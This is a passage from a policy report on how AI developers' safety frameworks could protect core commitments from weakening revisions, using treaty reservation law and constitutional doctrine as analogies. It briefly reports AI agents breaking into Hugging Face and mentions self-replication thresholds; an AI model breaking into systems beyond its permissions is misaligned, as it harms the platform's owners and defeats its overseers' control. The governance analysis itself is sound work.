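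Suppose every developer in the study had protected only its thresholds and consequences. These categories contain 69 and 60 material changes, or 129 of about 480. The published totals do not show how many of the 129 were weakenings, so estimating how many weakenings this protection would have covered requires an assumption. The estimates in the table are this report's calculations, not results of the study.

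| Assumption about the 129 changes | Weakenings reached | Share of all 230 weakenings |
|---|---|---|
| Weakenings are as common as among all material changes (48%) | 62 | 27% |
| None are additions, and 75% are weakenings, as among all changes to existing commitments | 97 | 42% |
| All are weakenings | 129 | 56% |

The first row is the most neutral guess. The third is an upper bound, and even then the list would not cover more than two fifths of the weakenings. Adding the role of outsiders to the list would raise the first estimate only to 31%, because it is the smallest category, with 20 changes. "Reached" means that a reviewer could have examined the change, and many of these changes would presumably have passed review.

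Counting every weakening equally understates the value of a short list. Of the twelve changes that Zhu quotes, eight concern thresholds or consequences, including the end of Meta's rule against releasing high-risk models. Zhu chose these examples for discussion, so they are not a representative sample. The four changes outside the short list concern OpenAI's commitment to outside access, Anthropic's security audits, Anthropic's promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and Microsoft's schedule for discussing improvements to its framework, which went from every six months to every twelve. A developer that weakened all four commitments could keep its thresholds and still miss much more easily that a model had crossed one.

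### How an implied core fails

A reviewer applying an implied core could examine all of these changes, but the developer would struggle to predict the result. Meta dropped its rule against releasing high-risk models and instead required strong evidence that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, even under attack. The old framework had also required staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level. The revision destroys the core if the core is "do not release models that are dangerous before safeguards", but leaves it intact, and arguably more precise, if the core is "do not release models that remain dangerous after safeguards". The old text partly supports both readings. Zhu coded the change as a weakening but also flagged it as going in both directions.

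India's judges had the same difficulty with the commission for judicial appointments. Reviewers can also favor the description that suits their own aims. The Indian ruling preserved judges' control over appointments, and the Slovak one shielded judges from vetting. Both courts had respectable arguments about independence, but each found that the constitution's unwritten core protected judges.

A panel that reviewed safety frameworks would have its own interests. If its members tested models for a living, they might conclude that outside testing was essential to every framework. Members who had spent years arguing for a pause in AI development might read a stop condition into a document that didn't quite contain one. They could do this honestly, because reviewers have to infer a core that isn't written down, and a vague text leaves room for their own convictions.

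Developers would probably respond by making their texts vaguer still. A reviewer could build a strict core on the public commitment that opened Anthropic's version 2.2, so a cautious lawyer would have reason to replace such a sentence with something about responsible progress. California's SB 53 already gives developers a reason to be vague, since Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' fuller, updated frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Fear of a reviewer cannot explain these gaps, because no reviewer has the power to void a revision, but they do suggest that developers are already comfortable with vague wording.

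Slovakia's parliament responded more directly in December 2020, when it amended the constitution to bar the Constitutional Court from reviewing constitutional amendments. A developer's board could do the same to a reviewer if the board controlled the clause that gave the reviewer its power.

### Mixed designs

Some of these weaknesses offset each other, so a drafter can combine the two kinds of core. One such design has a short list of protected commitments and a statement of their purpose. It also has a rule that extends the same protection to the definitions those commitments depend on, the provisions on who judges compliance, and the revision clause.

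It is safer to let the reviewer use the purpose statement only to decide whether a revision has emptied a listed commitment of substance. If the reviewer could void any revision that conflicted with the purpose, the core would be implied from the purpose rather than defined by the list. Suppose a framework lists its threshold for automated research and gives the purpose as "to warn us before AI systems speed up AI research beyond our ability to manage the risks". A reviewer could object to a definition that is met only after the acceleration has happened, because it gives no warning, but could not use the purpose to create an unlisted duty to publish research.

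The rule about definitions would cover Google DeepMind's edits, and counting the people who judge compliance would cover the disappearance of its councils. Two additions would deal with the other methods. First, moving a listed commitment to another document would count as removing it unless the same protection applied there. Second, the list would apply to any document that replaced the framework, whatever its title.

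But a rule that froze every definition would make a framework unworkable. Developers have good reasons to update their tests, and a short list could grow to cover most of the document, because nearly every term helps to define another. To let harmless changes through, the reviewer could apply the old and new definitions to the same set of real and hypothetical models. If every model that crossed the old threshold also crosses the new one, the change has not weakened the threshold for those cases. If any model crosses only the old one, the developer has to justify the difference or withdraw the change.

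Google DeepMind's revision would fail at the first step. A model that could double the pace of AI research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, met the old definition and does not meet the new one. The test works less well when a definition is so vague that nobody can say which models meet it. The reviewer should then treat the uncertainty as a reason to reject the change, since otherwise developers could pass the test by being unclear. The test also depends on someone thinking of the right hypothetical models, so it reduces the problem of unforeseen changes but doesn't solve it.

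The reviewer should also compare each revision with the text as it stood when the list took effect, not only with the previous version. This would expose gradual erosion, which Garlicki and Roznai doubt review can do much to prevent. Anyone who works only from the current text accepts every earlier unannounced change as the new baseline, as Zhu points out about auditors. Someone other than the developer would have to keep a copy of the original, because Anthropic has already withdrawn old versions of one document.

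### Who should write each part, and when

A company's founders are well placed to write its purpose statement. They can write it before they know which commitments will delay a profitable product, and they have reason to explain to employees and investors why the company exists. They are less suited to writing thresholds, because they know least about the dangers early on. Anthropic's stopgap measure of six months shows how quickly a careful early rule can become outdated.

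The board and its technical staff should write the definitions, since they know how the company tests its models and will have to update the tests. But they should not decide alone which commitments go on the list, because a board that chooses which of its own commitments are permanent will tend to choose those it expects to keep anyway.

Outside experts could draft the list from commitments that developers have already made. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, would be a convenient starting point. A list of what they all share would be modest, but drawing on the best practice in each area could make it more ambitious. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer matching the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, compared with a median of 18%. Some of those high scores come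 from companies that do not build the most advanced models. Such companies may find strict promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to carry them out.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that an outside organisation can draft almost an entire framework. METR wrote it as an imaginary developer would, based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and released it for anyone to use. METR cautions that the draft may not represent its view of an ideal framework. METR also assesses developers' work, as it did with Anthropic's Risk Report, but the same organisation should not both write a list and rule on what it means. This separation matters more for a list than for ordinary advice, because an author who also reviews can read into the list whatever the draft left out.

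A regulator has the strongest claim to write a minimum list for all developers because it answers to people outside the companies, and a common list would stop developers from competing by protecting less. But regulators move slowly, and a mistake in a common list affects every company at once. The list should therefore be short and leave the numbers to documents that are easier to change, provided the reviewer can check those changes as described above.

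The best time to adopt a list is after a developer has used its framework long enough to find the obvious errors, but before a model comes close to a listed threshold. Once a model is close, the developer will know how burdensome each commitment is and will be under pressure to leave out the most burdensome ones. The list could also set fixed dates, perhaps every three years, when its drafters may correct it with the reviewer's consent. Between those dates the board could still propose new definitions, but it could not reopen the list just because a model was ready for release.

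## The treaty test of "object and purpose"

A purpose statement helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can tell when a change defeats the purpose. Treaty lawyers have a test for this, which they developed for states that want to join a treaty without accepting all of it. The test works without a list of protected provisions.

### Reservations and the 1951 opinion

A state that joins a treaty can attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some of the treaty's provisions for that state. A statement that a government uses to limit its obligations is a reservation even if the government calls it a clarification. Reservations let more states join a treaty but make its rules less uniform.

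Traditionally, a state could join a treaty with a reservation only if every other party accepted it. The Genocide Convention, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted unanimously in December 1948, had no article on reservations. Several communist states then attached reservations, and other parties objected. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether a state could be a party if only some of the others accepted its reservation.

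In *Reservations to the Genocide Convention* (1951), the International Court of Justice concluded, by seven votes to five, that a state could make a reservation only if it was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The majority started from the principle that no party may "frustrate or impair" a convention's purpose by a unilateral decision or a side agreement. They reasoned that the drafters wanted as many states as possible to join, so an objection to a minor reservation should not keep a state out. But the drafters could not have meant to sacrifice the convention's object just to gain members. The majority also rejected the argument that sovereignty entitles a state to make any reservation it likes. They did not apply the test to an actual reservation, because the UN General Assembly had asked only abstract questions.

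The dissenters thought the test could not "produce final and consistent results". The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, agreed in 1951 but later changed its mind and put the test into its draft of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 19(c) of the convention, which states adopted in 1969, bars reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose (FCDO 1980). Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Articles 41 and 58 let some parties modify or suspend a treaty among themselves, but only if this is compatible with its object and purpose and does not harm the other parties' rights.

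### The Commission's definition

The Vienna Convention does not define "object and purpose". The International Law Commission attempted a definition in guideline 3.1.5 of a guide it finished in 2011, which the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) reproduces. Under that guideline, a reservation fails the test if it affects an essential element, one the treaty needs for its "general tenour", and thereby impairs the treaty's reason for existing (*raison d'être*). The guide is advice to states and courts, and its main author, Alain Pellet, notes in *The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* that the Commission did not write it as a draft convention.

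The Commission's 2007 commentary, published by the United Nations, explains the three parts. An essential element can be a rule, a right or an obligation, and need not be a single article. The "general tenour" is the balance of rights and obligations in the treaty, or the general idea behind it. The *raison d'être* may be obvious from the title, as with the Genocide Convention, or hard to state, as with a treaty that covers many subjects. A reservation fails the test only if all three parts are present, so a state can make a reservation to an important provision if the treaty still serves its purpose without that provision.

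Some members of the Commission thought this made it too easy to justify a reservation. In a debate recorded by the United Nations, one complained that the draft set far too many conditions. Most members replied that every reservation takes something away from a treaty, so a stricter test would leave states almost no room to make any.

To find the object and purpose, a reader starts with the treaty's terms, title and preamble, and may also look at its drafting history and how the parties have applied it. The 2007 commentary describes an attempt by two scholars, Buffard and Zemanek, to turn these steps into a method. They tried it on five treaties or groups of treaties but could not settle the object and purpose of four. The method worked only for treaties on specific rights, such as the 1979 convention on discrimination against women.

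### Two reservations

Saudi Arabia joined that convention in 2000 with a reservation that it would not have to observe any term that contradicted the norms of Islamic law. Most international lawyers who have written about such reservations consider them invalid, and the test shows why. The reservation affects an essential element because it reaches every article, including Article 2, in which states promise to end discrimination in their laws. That element is necessary to the treaty's general tenour because the rest of the convention depends on that promise. The reservation also undermines the convention's purpose of eliminating discrimination against women, because it commits the state to that purpose only where its existing law already agrees.

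Saudi Arabia did not list the norms it had in mind, so no other state could tell what it had agreed to. This holds even if, as Saudi Arabia could argue, the reservation applies only where there is a real conflict and such conflicts may be few. The Commission's guide requires a reservation to be clear enough for other states to assess, and this one fails that requirement too.

Rwanda's reservation to the Genocide Convention is harder to judge. Article IX lets a party take a dispute about genocide to the International Court of Justice, and Rwanda excluded it when it joined in 1975. The Democratic Republic of the Congo later sued Rwanda and argued that the reservation was invalid. In 2006 the Court disagreed, because Rwanda still had all its duties to prevent and punish genocide and had only refused to let the Court rule on them. Under the Commission's guide, a state may likewise opt out of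 a provision on dispute settlement or monitoring unless the provision is essential to the treaty's reason for existing.

Five of the judges who voted for that result wrote separately that the question deserved another look, since the convention relies on states to hold each other to account. The question came up again in 2025, when the Court dismissed Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates because of a similar reservation. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* quotes a commentator, Becker, who argues that so many states made this reservation when they joined that the convention "cemented" the Court's role as optional. The article replies that a practice being common does not show that it is lawful.

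The two sides describe the Genocide Convention's purpose at different levels of generality. If the purpose is to outlaw genocide, it survives without Article IX, but the article looks essential if the purpose is to make states answer for genocide. Judges applying India's basic structure doctrine faced the same choice over the judicial appointments commission, and the International Law Commission's three-part definition of object and purpose does not remove it.

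### Who decides

In 1951 the Court left each state to judge a reservation for itself, and the Vienna Convention largely keeps this system. A state that does not object within twelve months of being notified has normally accepted the reservation. If it does object, the treaty still applies between the two states unless the objector clearly refuses. But the provisions covered by the reservation do not apply between them to the extent of the reservation, so an objection can leave the reserving state with roughly what it wanted.

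Governments also have little reason to object to a reservation to a human rights treaty, because the people it harms usually live in the reserving state. About a dozen European governments objected to the Saudi reservation, but Saudi Arabia remained a party. Humphrey Waldock, who led the Commission's early work on the law of treaties, wrote in 1962 that the test might be workable if an independent body could always apply it, "but that is not the case".

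The Commission's 2011 guide partly fixes this by providing that an invalid reservation is void whether or not anyone objects, and that another state's acceptance does not make it valid. A 2010 United Nations commentary explains that such an acceptance would amount to a side agreement of the kind Article 41 forbids. The guide also recognises that courts and monitoring bodies may assess reservations. A court's assessment binds the parties to a case if its judgment does, while a monitoring body's assessment has no more legal force than its findings normally have.

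### Striking the reservation or losing the party

The Vienna Convention does not specify what happens to a state whose reservation is invalid. One answer is to strike the reservation and hold the state to the whole treaty, which lawyers call severance. The other is to treat the state as never having joined. A League of Nations committee took the second view between the wars, holding that an unaccepted reservation was void, "like the signature to which it is attached" (quoted in a later United Nations report).

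The European Court of Human Rights chose severance in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). Marlène Belilos was fined for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration in Lausanne, and a police board rather than a court decided the facts of her case. Switzerland relied on a declaration about the right to a fair trial, made when it ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges treated the declaration as a reservation and found it invalid, mainly because it was too general. They applied a specific rule in the Convention rather than the object and purpose test. They then held Switzerland to the full right, reasoning that it plainly regarded itself as a party with or without the declaration. Later that year, a proposal to leave the Convention failed by one vote in the upper house of the Swiss parliament.

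*Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995) went further. Titina Loizidou could not reach her property in northern Cyprus, which Turkish troops controlled. Turkey had accepted the European Court's jurisdiction only for events on Turkish territory, and it argued that if this limit was invalid, so was its whole acceptance. The Court struck out the limit but held Turkey to the rest of its acceptance. It reasoned that if each state could choose its own terms of enforcement, the European Convention would be less effective as a "constitutional instrument of European public order". It added that Turkey had knowingly taken the risk that its limit would be found invalid.

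The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, claimed a similar role in its General Comment 24 of 1994. It argued that it had to assess reservations itself because other states' objections were too unreliable a guide, and that invalid reservations would normally be severed. Three governments objected. The United States, which had joined in 1992 with a reservation allowing the execution of people for crimes committed before they were eighteen, replied that its reservations were part of its consent, so nobody could remove them and keep the consent. France argued that a state whose reservation was incompatible with the Covenant was not a party to it. The United Kingdom took much the same view of fundamentally incompatible reservations. It accepted that severance might sometimes work, but only if it also removed the treaty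 provision to which the reservation applied.

Severing an invalid reservation binds a state to something it expressly refused, but treating the state as a non-party takes all the treaty's protection away from the people it covers. The Commission settled on a presumption that the state remains bound without the reservation, unless it has shown that it would not have joined on those terms, which it may declare at any time. This seems the best of the three answers because it makes the state choose openly between the whole treaty and none of it.

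### A treaty with one party

The object and purpose test restrains a state that departs from a text it shares with others, but not all the parties acting together. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, and Article 40 gives each party the right to take part in the decision. An amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. If every party agrees, they can remove the treaty's most essential element or, under Article 54, end the treaty.

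A company that revises its own safety framework is the framework's only party. In treaty terms, it has amended the text with the consent of everyone whose consent it needs, rather than made a reservation. A reviewer can therefore use the test to describe what the company has done, but not as a ground for calling the revision void.

International law has a doctrine for unilateral promises. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. The International Law Commission later adopted guiding principles on such declarations, and *Reservations as Unilateral Acts* notes that the Commission drew on them for its advice on interpreting reservations. The principles bar a state from revoking a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on what the declaration says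 about revocation, who relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed. The analogy to AI safety commitments is limited because a company is not a state and most safety frameworks explicitly allow the company to revise them.

The Vienna Convention sets two limits that bind treaty parties even when they all agree. Under Article 53, they cannot agree to violate a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which international law permits no exceptions. Under Article 37, if they gave a state outside the treaty a right they meant to be irrevocable, they need that state's consent to revoke it. The second limit is a better model for a developer, which could give a named outsider a right over its stop condition and promise not to revoke that right without the outsider's consent.

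### Promises that several companies share

The test fits better where companies have agreed to a common text. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company that later removes every stop condition from its framework departs from a text it shares with the others, much like a state that makes a reservation to a treaty.

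A company that weakens a commitment after joining resembles a state that makes a late reservation, which treaty law treats more strictly. Under the Commission's guide, a state may not add a reservation after joining, or widen an existing one, if any other party opposes it, unless the treaty allows it. If a party does oppose it, the state's earlier position stands. By analogy, a single company could stop another from weakening its commitments by opposing the change.

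The companies that made the Seoul commitments would probably not object if one of them loosened its framework. The International Court of Justice observed in 1951 that parties to a humanitarian convention have only a common interest, not individual ones. The Seoul companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but they also compete, and a company that sees a rival loosen its framework may prefer to follow. The commitments are voluntary, name no reviewer, and let each company set its own thresholds, so a company could raise its threshold and still claim to comply.

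The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a closer match. Its safety chapter allows a signatory to go ahead with a model only if the signatory finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. Unlike a company's own framework, the Code does not belong to the companies that adopt it. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the EU's AI Office, so signatories cannot rewrite it, even together. Companies can accept part of it, as xAI did in 2025 by signing only the safety chapter. A signatory can also leave, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

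### A version for safety frameworks

Suppose a developer does give an outside reviewer power over its framework. A version of the test could then run as follows:

1. Establish the framework's object and purpose from its title, opening statement and terms as they stood on a fixed date.
2. Identify what the revision changes in practice, whatever the developer calls it. If the wording is too vague to tell, reject the revision.
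3. Ask whether the framework as a whole depends on the element that the revision changes.
4. Ask whether the framework would still do what it was for, counting this revision together with all those since the fixed date.

If a revision fails, the previous text stays in force. This is easier to justify than severance in treaty law, because the developer has already operated under the old text and never made its consent to it conditional on the new one.

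Fixing the purpose at a set date departs from treaty practice. The 2007 commentary quotes the British jurist Gerald Fitzmaurice, who thought a treaty's purpose could develop with experience. That is reasonable when many states shape the purpose together, but an AI developer that is the only party could change the purpose through its own conduct and then cite the new purpose to defend a revision. The AI version of the test should also always treat the reviewer's role as essential, unlike the rule that let Rwanda opt out of the Court's jurisdiction.

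Suppose a framework opens with a promise not to release any model that could help untrained people make biological weapons until safeguards are in place. In the first revision, the developer replaces a written virology exam for the model with a trial in which untrained volunteers plan laboratory work, half of them with the model's help. The framework needs a reliable way to detect the danger, but it doesn't have to be this exam. If the trial detects the danger at least as well, the purpose is intact and the revision passes. If the trial has so few volunteers that it would rarely detect a real difference between the groups, the framework still includes a test but no longer has a reliable way to detect the danger, so the revision fails. The reviewer would need technical help to tell these cases apart.

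In the second revision, the developer keeps its thresholds, tests and public reports, but replaces every consequence of crossing a threshold with a promise to "take the results into account". The framework depended on those consequences, which the thresholds and tests existed to trigger. Without them it is only a reporting programme, so the revision fails the object and purpose test.

The developer might reply that public reporting also makes people safer, so the purpose is the same. In a debate recorded by the United Nations, one member of the Commission thought that a treaty's object is its essential content and its purpose is the goal it pursues, and that a reservation should not go against either. The developer in the example still has the goal of safety, as nearly any developer would claim to, but it has removed the content that committed it to act.

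Most real revisions, including Anthropic's of February 2026, fall between these two. The test is also lenient by design. It would probably have allowed Microsoft to discuss its framework less often, and it might have allowed OpenAI to drop its commitment to outside access. To catch changes like these, a reviewer would need a list as well as the test.

A reviewer who cannot keep the old text in force could still use the remedy that France preferred and declare that the developer is no longer a party. For example, whoever keeps the list of companies that have made the Seoul commitments could remove a company whose framework no longer contains any stop condition. Removal would not restore the deleted commitment, but the company could no longer claim credit for it.

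## Which AI safety commitments could be made unamendable

A list of protected commitments should be short, since every entry takes a decision away from people who may later know more. Four criteria can help a drafter choose the entries:

1. The commitment stays right as knowledge about risk changes.
2. Someone outside the company can check whether the company is keeping it.
3. The company can keep it whatever its rivals do.
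4. The framework loses its point without it.

### Why these four

AI developers soon revised some of their early commitments about risk. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first version, of September 2023, automatically required stricter safeguards for a model able to survive and copy itself without human help. Thirteen months later Anthropic decided that this ability did not call for those safeguards and made it a trigger for further evaluation instead. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025 and moved nuclear risks to a lower category. Some of these changes may have been mistakes, but an unamendable text would have blocked the good ones too.

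Outside checking matters because a board that cannot delete a burdensome commitment has more reason to break it quietly. A quiet breach is much harder for the public to detect than a deletion from a published text. Making a commitment unamendable without outside checking could therefore leave the public worse informed than if the board could revise it openly.

It is hard to find commitments that are both lasting and easy to check. Numerical thresholds are easy to check but go out of date, while broad principles last but mean different things to different readers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Outsiders could check a perplexity score, but it may not track danger for long. Such a threshold belongs among the definitions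 that a developer can update with a reviewer's consent.

The criterion about rivals excludes only commitments that would force a company out of frontier development or, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its unilateral stop condition, let less careful developers set the pace. It is still the criterion most open to objection, because it seems to let commercial pressure decide what deserves protection, and a commitment that demands nothing of a company is hardly worth protecting. But a company that entrenches one of the excluded commitments will look for an escape when rivals press it, and that will harm anyone who trusted the commitment. thezvi complained that Anthropic's February 2026 revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

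The last criterion keeps the list short and also allows commitments that the other entries depend on, as India's basic features depend on judicial review. A candidate that fails one of the four criteria may still belong in the ordinary text, or a drafter may be able to reword it so that it passes.

### Publication, outside access and staff reports

A commitment to publish every revision with reasons meets all four criteria. New discoveries about AI do not make it wrong, anyone can check it, and rivals gain little from reading a changelog. A framework that its author could rewrite in secret would also reassure nobody. Anthropic promises to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log". The changelog shows no loosening of this promise, but its two-sentence entry for version 3.0, the largest revision so far, describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a summary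 elsewhere. A protected version should require the full list of changes that Zhu proposes, with a reason for each.

Developers have more clearly loosened their commitments on outside access. OpenAI once promised to keep enabling external research. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead provides for independent evaluation "when available and feasible", and only if OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing. Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. In July, however, Anthropic specified that different reviewers may read different sections, so no single outsider has to see the whole argument.

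A list of unamendable commitments should guarantee that at least one reviewer with no stake in the company sees all the evidence behind a decision to go ahead with a dangerous model. It should leave out the rules on timing and redaction, which will need updating. Reviewers know whether they received the access they were promised, and Anthropic's policy lets them publish concerns about how the company treated them. Access could lead to leaks, but confidentiality terms can reduce that risk, and the burden of giving access depends little on what rivals do. Anthropic has sometimes given more access than its policy requires. It invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

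Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken its own rules. Anthropic promises to "protect reporters from retaliation", to offer more than one recipient for a report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. OpenAI promises to investigate any employee's report of a violation. These commitments do not depend on what models can do or how rivals behave. Outsiders can check the contracts but will often miss retaliation, because it may look like an ordinary decision about pay or promotion.

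Anthropic's changelog does not mention any weakening of this protection, but in July 2026 the company reduced what many employees can see. All staff with regular clearance used to receive fully unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now has to share those with only 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company's explanation, that some material is too sensitive to share so widely as it grows, is plausible, but employees are less able to report a breach if they cannot see the evidence of it.

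### The reviewing body, the revision clause and the purpose

No developer has given an outside body the power to void a revision to its safety commitments, so there is no such commitment to weaken. The closest current provision bars reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports from having "a financial interest in Anthropic" or close personal relationships with anyone there.

This rule shows that even a sensible detail can become outdated. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and if the company joins the main stock indexes, a reviewer with an ordinary index fund could own a tiny part of it. A list of unamendable commitments should therefore protect the reviewing body's existence, its access to evidence and its members' job security, but leave the definition of a financial interest open to correction. A company can set up such a body whatever its rivals do, and outsiders can check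 who pays and dismisses its members. Without the body, the other commitments on the list are only declaratory, like France's protection of its republican form of government.

A list of unamendable commitments must also protect the revision clause, or the board could amend that clause to remove the limits on its own power, as India's Parliament attempted through section 55. But Anthropic's current clause has the board decide "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Trust), so freezing it would make the board's control permanent. A drafter should first add a requirement for the reviewer's consent and then forbid only changes that make revision easier. The changelog records no loosening of the current clause, but the clause contains few restrictions that could be loosened.

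A company with two safety frameworks needs to protect the revision clauses in both. Otherwise, it could move a commitment into the unprotected framework and amend it there. OpenAI, for example, has the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own section on updates and approval. OpenAI (2026) published the latter in May to show how its practices fit new laws, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

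A company's public purpose lasts well, but it is almost impossible to check whether the company is following it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework states its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, repeats that mission and describes building an automated AI researcher as part of the work towards it. Under the framework, if OpenAI had a superhuman research agent, it would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The mission can therefore justify both building such a system and stopping work on it.

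Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but version 3.4 states the aim of making the benefits of the company's models "exceed their costs". The newer wording allows large benefits to offset large risks, and outsiders have no agreed way to weigh one against the other. A reviewer could use either statement to interpret the list of unamendable commitments, but neither would work as an entry on it.

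### An absolute stop condition

The stop condition is the most essential candidate, because without one a framework can be used to warn the public of a danger but not to make the company stop. It is also the hardest commitment for a company to keep on its own.

OpenAI still has a stop condition. Its framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Another section requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI sets the standard, so it also decides when the halt ends.

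Events in 2026 tested that arrangement. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the company's framework and reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the April 2025 version was still current, and the company does not appear to have replaced it since.

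An absolute stop condition applies whatever other developers do. The opening commitment in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an example. Such a condition can remain appropriate for a long time if it does not name particular tests. Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but they would need inside access to know whether training had stopped.

Recent pauses show that a company can withstand some of the competitive harm of pausing alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, and both companies chose when to pause and for how long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, noted that American developers are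 rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose its place at the frontier during an open-ended pause.

A fixed waiting period is easier to keep. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. The difference roughly indicates how much delay the company will accept without its rivals. A list of unamendable commitments could protect a short wait, which gives people time to examine a model but does not guarantee they will find it safe.

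Both companies also make absolute promises outside their frameworks. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. It has also promised to "slow or stop" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. A board could make one of these promises unamendable without giving up anything its leaders claim to want. But whether the promises apply depends on what those leaders believe, which outsiders cannot check.

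### Stop conditions that depend on rivals

Under an exception in its framework, OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards in an area if another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

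These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They also allow safety standards to fall gradually across the industry. A rival's careless release increases the danger everyone already faces, so the extra danger from OpenAI's adjustment may look small. If another developer with a similar exception then loosens its own safeguards in response to OpenAI, each company can still stay a little safer than the one it is following.

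Appendix A of Anthropic's policy creates a commitment to delay that applies only in particular competitive situations, rather than relaxing a general commitment when rivals behave badly.

One version applies only if Anthropic has a lead, meaning that it has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A company that is well ahead can keep this commitment alone, because it can slow down without losing the lead to someone less careful.

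However, the commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, and Anthropic can drop it once it no longer believes the lead is significant. If developers are only months apart, the commitment will rarely apply and may soon expire. An outsider could not easily check Anthropic's judgement without knowing what its rivals have yet to announce. "Highly capable" also refers only to automated AI research, so a model's ability to help design a new biological weapon would not trigger the delay. Every change to the research threshold, including the July 2026 revision that narrowed it, also changes the reach of Appendix A.

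The reciprocal version applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay development and deployment until it can. This is fair to a company that wants to be careful but fears losing to rivals that are not. But a single competitor that can't make this argument would release Anthropic from the commitment, and outsiders would need evidence about every competitor to check whether it applies.

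Neither version covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix, but it does not commit to it. It does have one useful rule for such a race, which requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead largely because competitors would create much of the risk anyway. That gives the Trust a veto over a decision about risk, although it has none over revisions to the policy.

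The OpenAI and Anthropic texts differ most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI's stop condition remains in force until the company confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's commitments to delay do not begin until it has evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's default is better for a protected core. A drafter could improve it by having an outside reviewer confirm the exception and making each exception expire after a fixed period. A company could probably keep to this version, since the reviewer could relax it once a careless rival had released a dangerous model, but the company would still be exposed to a rival that trained such a model in secret.

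A drafter must also decide what ends a halt. One option is to require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such a requirement can last longer than a requirement to pass a particular test, because the developer can use new evidence. A safety case is harder to use for controlling training than for controlling release, because the finished model does not exist yet and the argument has to rely more on containing and monitoring the model.

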